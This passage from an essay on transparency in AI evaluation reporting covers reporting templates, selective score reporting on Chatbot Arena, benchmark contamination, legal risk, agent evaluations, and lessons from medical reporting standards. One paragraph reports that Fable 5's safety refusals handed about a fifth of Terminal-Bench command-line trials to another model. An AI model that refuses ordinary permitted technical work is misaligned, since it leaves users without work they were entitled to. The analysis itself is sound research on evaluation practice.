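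Developers also have to decide which template to use. *Evaluation Cards* compares itself with 15 other templates, data formats and evaluation tools, and new ones keep appearing. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes Fairness Cards, which would require developers to disclose prompt templates, refusals and variation between runs. These additions are sensible, but they overlap with existing templates, and a developer who used several would have to enter the same settings, such as temperature, in each one.

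A common standard is most useful when rivals use it too, so going first is unattractive. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, each gains 1 unit of benefit for every rival that uses the same form, and filling it in takes effort equal to 5 units. If all ten adopt it, each gains $9-5=4$. A developer that adopts it alone loses 5. Every developer would prefer universal adoption to the present situation, but none has a reason to start.

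A new template meant to replace all the others would probably repeat the problem. A better approach is a short core that every template shares, with extra fields for biology, bias or agents. Converters could then copy the core from one format to another. It helps if someone other than a developer chooses the core. *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* (Bernard, 2024) summarises a proposal by many of the index's researchers that lists independent specification as one of six features of a good transparency report. Social media companies had largely chosen the contents of their own reports, which made the reports hard to compare.

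### Choosing which results to show

A common form doesn't help much if developers can choose which model and result to enter. The best-known dispute over this concerns the voting website Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the scores they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4.

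Publishing the best of 27 equally good versions inflates a score just as publishing the best of 11 configurations does. The expected gain is about twice the standard error, so with a standard error of five rating points, about ten points of the score would be luck. Singh and colleagues also argued that large companies received more of the site's voting data, which they could use for training. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for less than a third.

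LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its policy of testing unreleased models was public. It also objected that one result, a relative gain of up to 112% from training on data from the site, came from a fixed benchmark with an automated judge instead of votes on the site. That is a fair objection to using the figure to estimate leaderboard gains. The effect of a lucky early score also shrinks as people vote on the released model. But to judge an early score, readers would still need to know how many versions the company tried. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticises, although their motives don't affect the count of private versions.

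Llama 4 also shows that a developer can release a different model from the one that earned the high score. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place Arena result for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at around 32nd. Meta had disclosed its use of the experimental version, but only in small print. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the disclosure clearer.

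Developers sometimes have a good reason to keep a version private. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners because it lacked some of the safeguards in Fable 5, the public configuration of the same model. The remedy is to label each score with the exact version and state whether the public can use it. To address selective reporting, a leaderboard operator can publish the number of versions each company tested, including those it withdrew. The operator already has this information, so readers don't have to rely on the developer to disclose it.

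### Leaked items and legal risk

None of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, not even IBM. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions, but 10% of the benchmark's items leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score is

$$0.1\times100\%+0.9\times70\%=73\%$$

and readers will attribute the extra three points to ability. A developer could search its training data for the test items, then publish both the overlap and the score on the remaining 90%. OpenAI did a version of this for GPT-3 in 2020, so it isn't a new technique. Such searches can miss paraphrases and translations, and a model doesn't necessarily memorise every item it has seen. The second score would still be more informative than silence. Evaluators who keep test items private to prevent leaks can still let researchers see them under an agreement.

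Legal risk probably discourages disclosure about training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and a developer that reports finding a commercial exam or textbook in its data may be giving evidence to future plaintiffs. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk tests could also lead to lawsuits from people harmed by those risks. This would help explain why 12 companies published capability results at release but only four published risk results. Marketing would also help explain the difference, and the index can't separate the two explanations. All 13 companies did publish their terms of use, which can help them in court.

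A safe harbour could reduce the risk by preventing courts from treating a good-faith disclosure as an admission of fault. It would need limits, because a company shouldn't escape liability for a known danger by mentioning it deep in a long document. Developers can also give sensitive details to a regulator or attester and explain publicly why they left a field blank. The index already gives companies credit when they clearly explain that a contract forbids a disclosure.

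Companies may need less secrecy than they think. Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both described how they protect their model weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point for that disclosure.

### Agents in templates for single answers

Most older templates assume that one model answers one question. An agent's score may depend on tools, a time limit, earlier failed attempts and even a second model. Digital Applied reports that in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, a safety refusal led the system to switch to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. Suppose Fable succeeded in 85% of the trials it finished itself and Opus in 65% of those it took over. The combined score would be

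$$0.791\times85\%+0.209\times65\%\approx81\%$$

A single row labelled "Fable 5: 81%" would be accurate for a customer who gets the same automatic switch to another model. It would mislead a researcher studying Fable 5 itself, or a customer whose software handles refusals differently. The developer should therefore report how often the other model took over and give a separate success rate for each model. Even these rates wouldn't compare the two models fairly, because the tasks that trigger a refusal may be unusually hard.

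MIT's AI Agent Index has a template designed for agents, with entries for interoperability and for how an agent behaves on other people's websites. These entries describe the product, but to interpret a test, readers also need a record of the run, including the scaffold, permitted tools, budget, number of attempts and any human help. Agent developers change these parts often, so a fixed list of fields will soon be out of date. A standard could require a small set of fields and a complete log, which later researchers can search for details the fields leave out.

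### What happened in medicine

Medical researchers have had a reporting standard, CONSORT, since 1996. It lists what a report on a randomised clinical trial should contain. Hundreds of journals endorse it, often just by recommending it in their instructions to authors.

In 2012, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues reviewed 50 evaluations of CONSORT, covering 16,604 trials, for the Cochrane Collaboration. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 outcomes, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. These reports were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment, which prevents the people enrolling patients from knowing which treatment comes next. If 25% of reports in other journals described it, about 45% of those in endorsing journals would. That would be a large improvement, but most reports would still not describe this basic safeguard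 against bias.

The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. Journals that endorse CONSORT may already have had better editors and authors, and the reviewers rated the validity of many evaluations as low or unclear. An earlier systematic review of eight studies (Plint et al., 2006) reached similar conclusions. Endorsement probably helps somewhat, but neither review shows that it is enough.

Studies of stronger and weaker policies suggest why. Hopewell and colleagues (2012) counted how many of nine often-omitted items appeared in trial abstracts in five leading medical journals, before and after CONSORT published guidance on abstracts. The average rose by about 1.5 items in the two journals that actively enforced the guidance and showed no clear change in the three that didn't. With so few journals, something else could have contributed, but the timing makes enforcement a plausible cause.

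Requiring a form can achieve very little by itself. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 1,689 manuscripts about animal research submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. For half of them, the journal asked the authors for a completed checklist from ARRIVE, a similar standard for animal studies. No paper in either group fully complied. Full compliance is a demanding measure, but of the individual items, only the one on how the animals were kept clearly improved.

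AI developers face even weaker enforcement because they can publish model reports on their own websites without an editor's approval. A developer that endorses a standard is promising to check its own compliance. The closest equivalents to a journal editor are the sites that list models, the customers who buy them and the governments that regulate them.

### Conversion, defaults, purchasing and law

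Automatic conversion saves the most work because nobody has to re-enter settings that a harness has already logged. But it can't supply the purpose of the test or show other configurations that the developer ran elsewhere.

Software is less reliable when it has to search finished documents. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to look for disclosures by the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average per company, it found additional information for 13 indicators but missed information that people had found for eight. It was good at finding facts scattered across many web pages but worse at reading long technical documents, and people had to remove irrelevant results. Conversion therefore works well for filling in settings but poorly for certifying that a report is complete. It also doesn't remove the incentive to hide bad results. In the disclosure model with half the readers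 naive, eliminating the cost reduces silence only from 47% to 33%.

Platform defaults can change how readers respond to missing details. A leaderboard could print "harness not reported" beside a score, or exclude incomplete entries from its main ranking. If this made every reader sceptical, non-reporting in the model would fall from 47% to 20% with no change in the cost of reporting. The real effect would be smaller, because readers can ignore the label, as they do missing details.

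There is some encouraging evidence from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which for 2019 introduced a reproducibility checklist and began to expect authors to submit code, though it didn't make code compulsory. Pineau and colleagues (2021) reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three-quarters in a year. The new policy may not explain the whole rise, because there was no comparison group and researchers were already becoming more open. NeurIPS also had influence over authors because they wanted to publish there. A leaderboard has similar influence over a developer seeking attention, but less over a company that is already famous. Its operators may even hesitate to exclude a famous model, because visitors come to see it.

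Large customers can discourage silence by refusing to buy without a report. If silence cost a developer a further 20 points in lost sales, the share of silent developers in the same example would again fall from 47% to 20%. The index is consistent with this, since its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. But those companies may have fewer secrets, and one company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a business focused on enterprise customers.

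Purchasing rules work only if the buyer asks for something specific. The US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in December 2025 to request a model, system or data card when buying language models. A card can meet that request without naming the evaluation harness. A contract could instead require the core fields, a score from the version on sale, and permission to rerun a sample of the test. Small customers can't negotiate such terms, but they benefit if the developer publishes the report.

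Public buyers may also find it useful to score documentation before they choose a model. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, graded 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act. Scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42. Apertus 70B, which Swiss AI designed to comply with the Act, scored highest. This suggests that legal requirements can shape documentation when a developer plans for them from the start, but we can't tell from one unusually open project how commercial developers will respond.

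A legal mandate is the only one of these measures that reaches developers who don't need a leaderboard or a particular customer, but its effect depends on what it covers. Bernard noted that in 2024, six laws, drafts and voluntary codes each called for only 5 to 30 of the index's 100 indicators. The newer state laws on frontier models still require few details about methods. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher in the 2025 index than those that didn't, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models, not because they described their tests better.

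Enforcement matters as much as coverage. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results in a public registry within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials due to report. Only 41% had met the deadline, and 64% had posted results at all. The law allowed large daily fines, but the government hadn't imposed any. An AI regulator could check much of a developer's compliance automatically, because software can detect whether a report includes a harness, a model version and a number of trials. Verifying those entries would still require someone to rerun part of the test.
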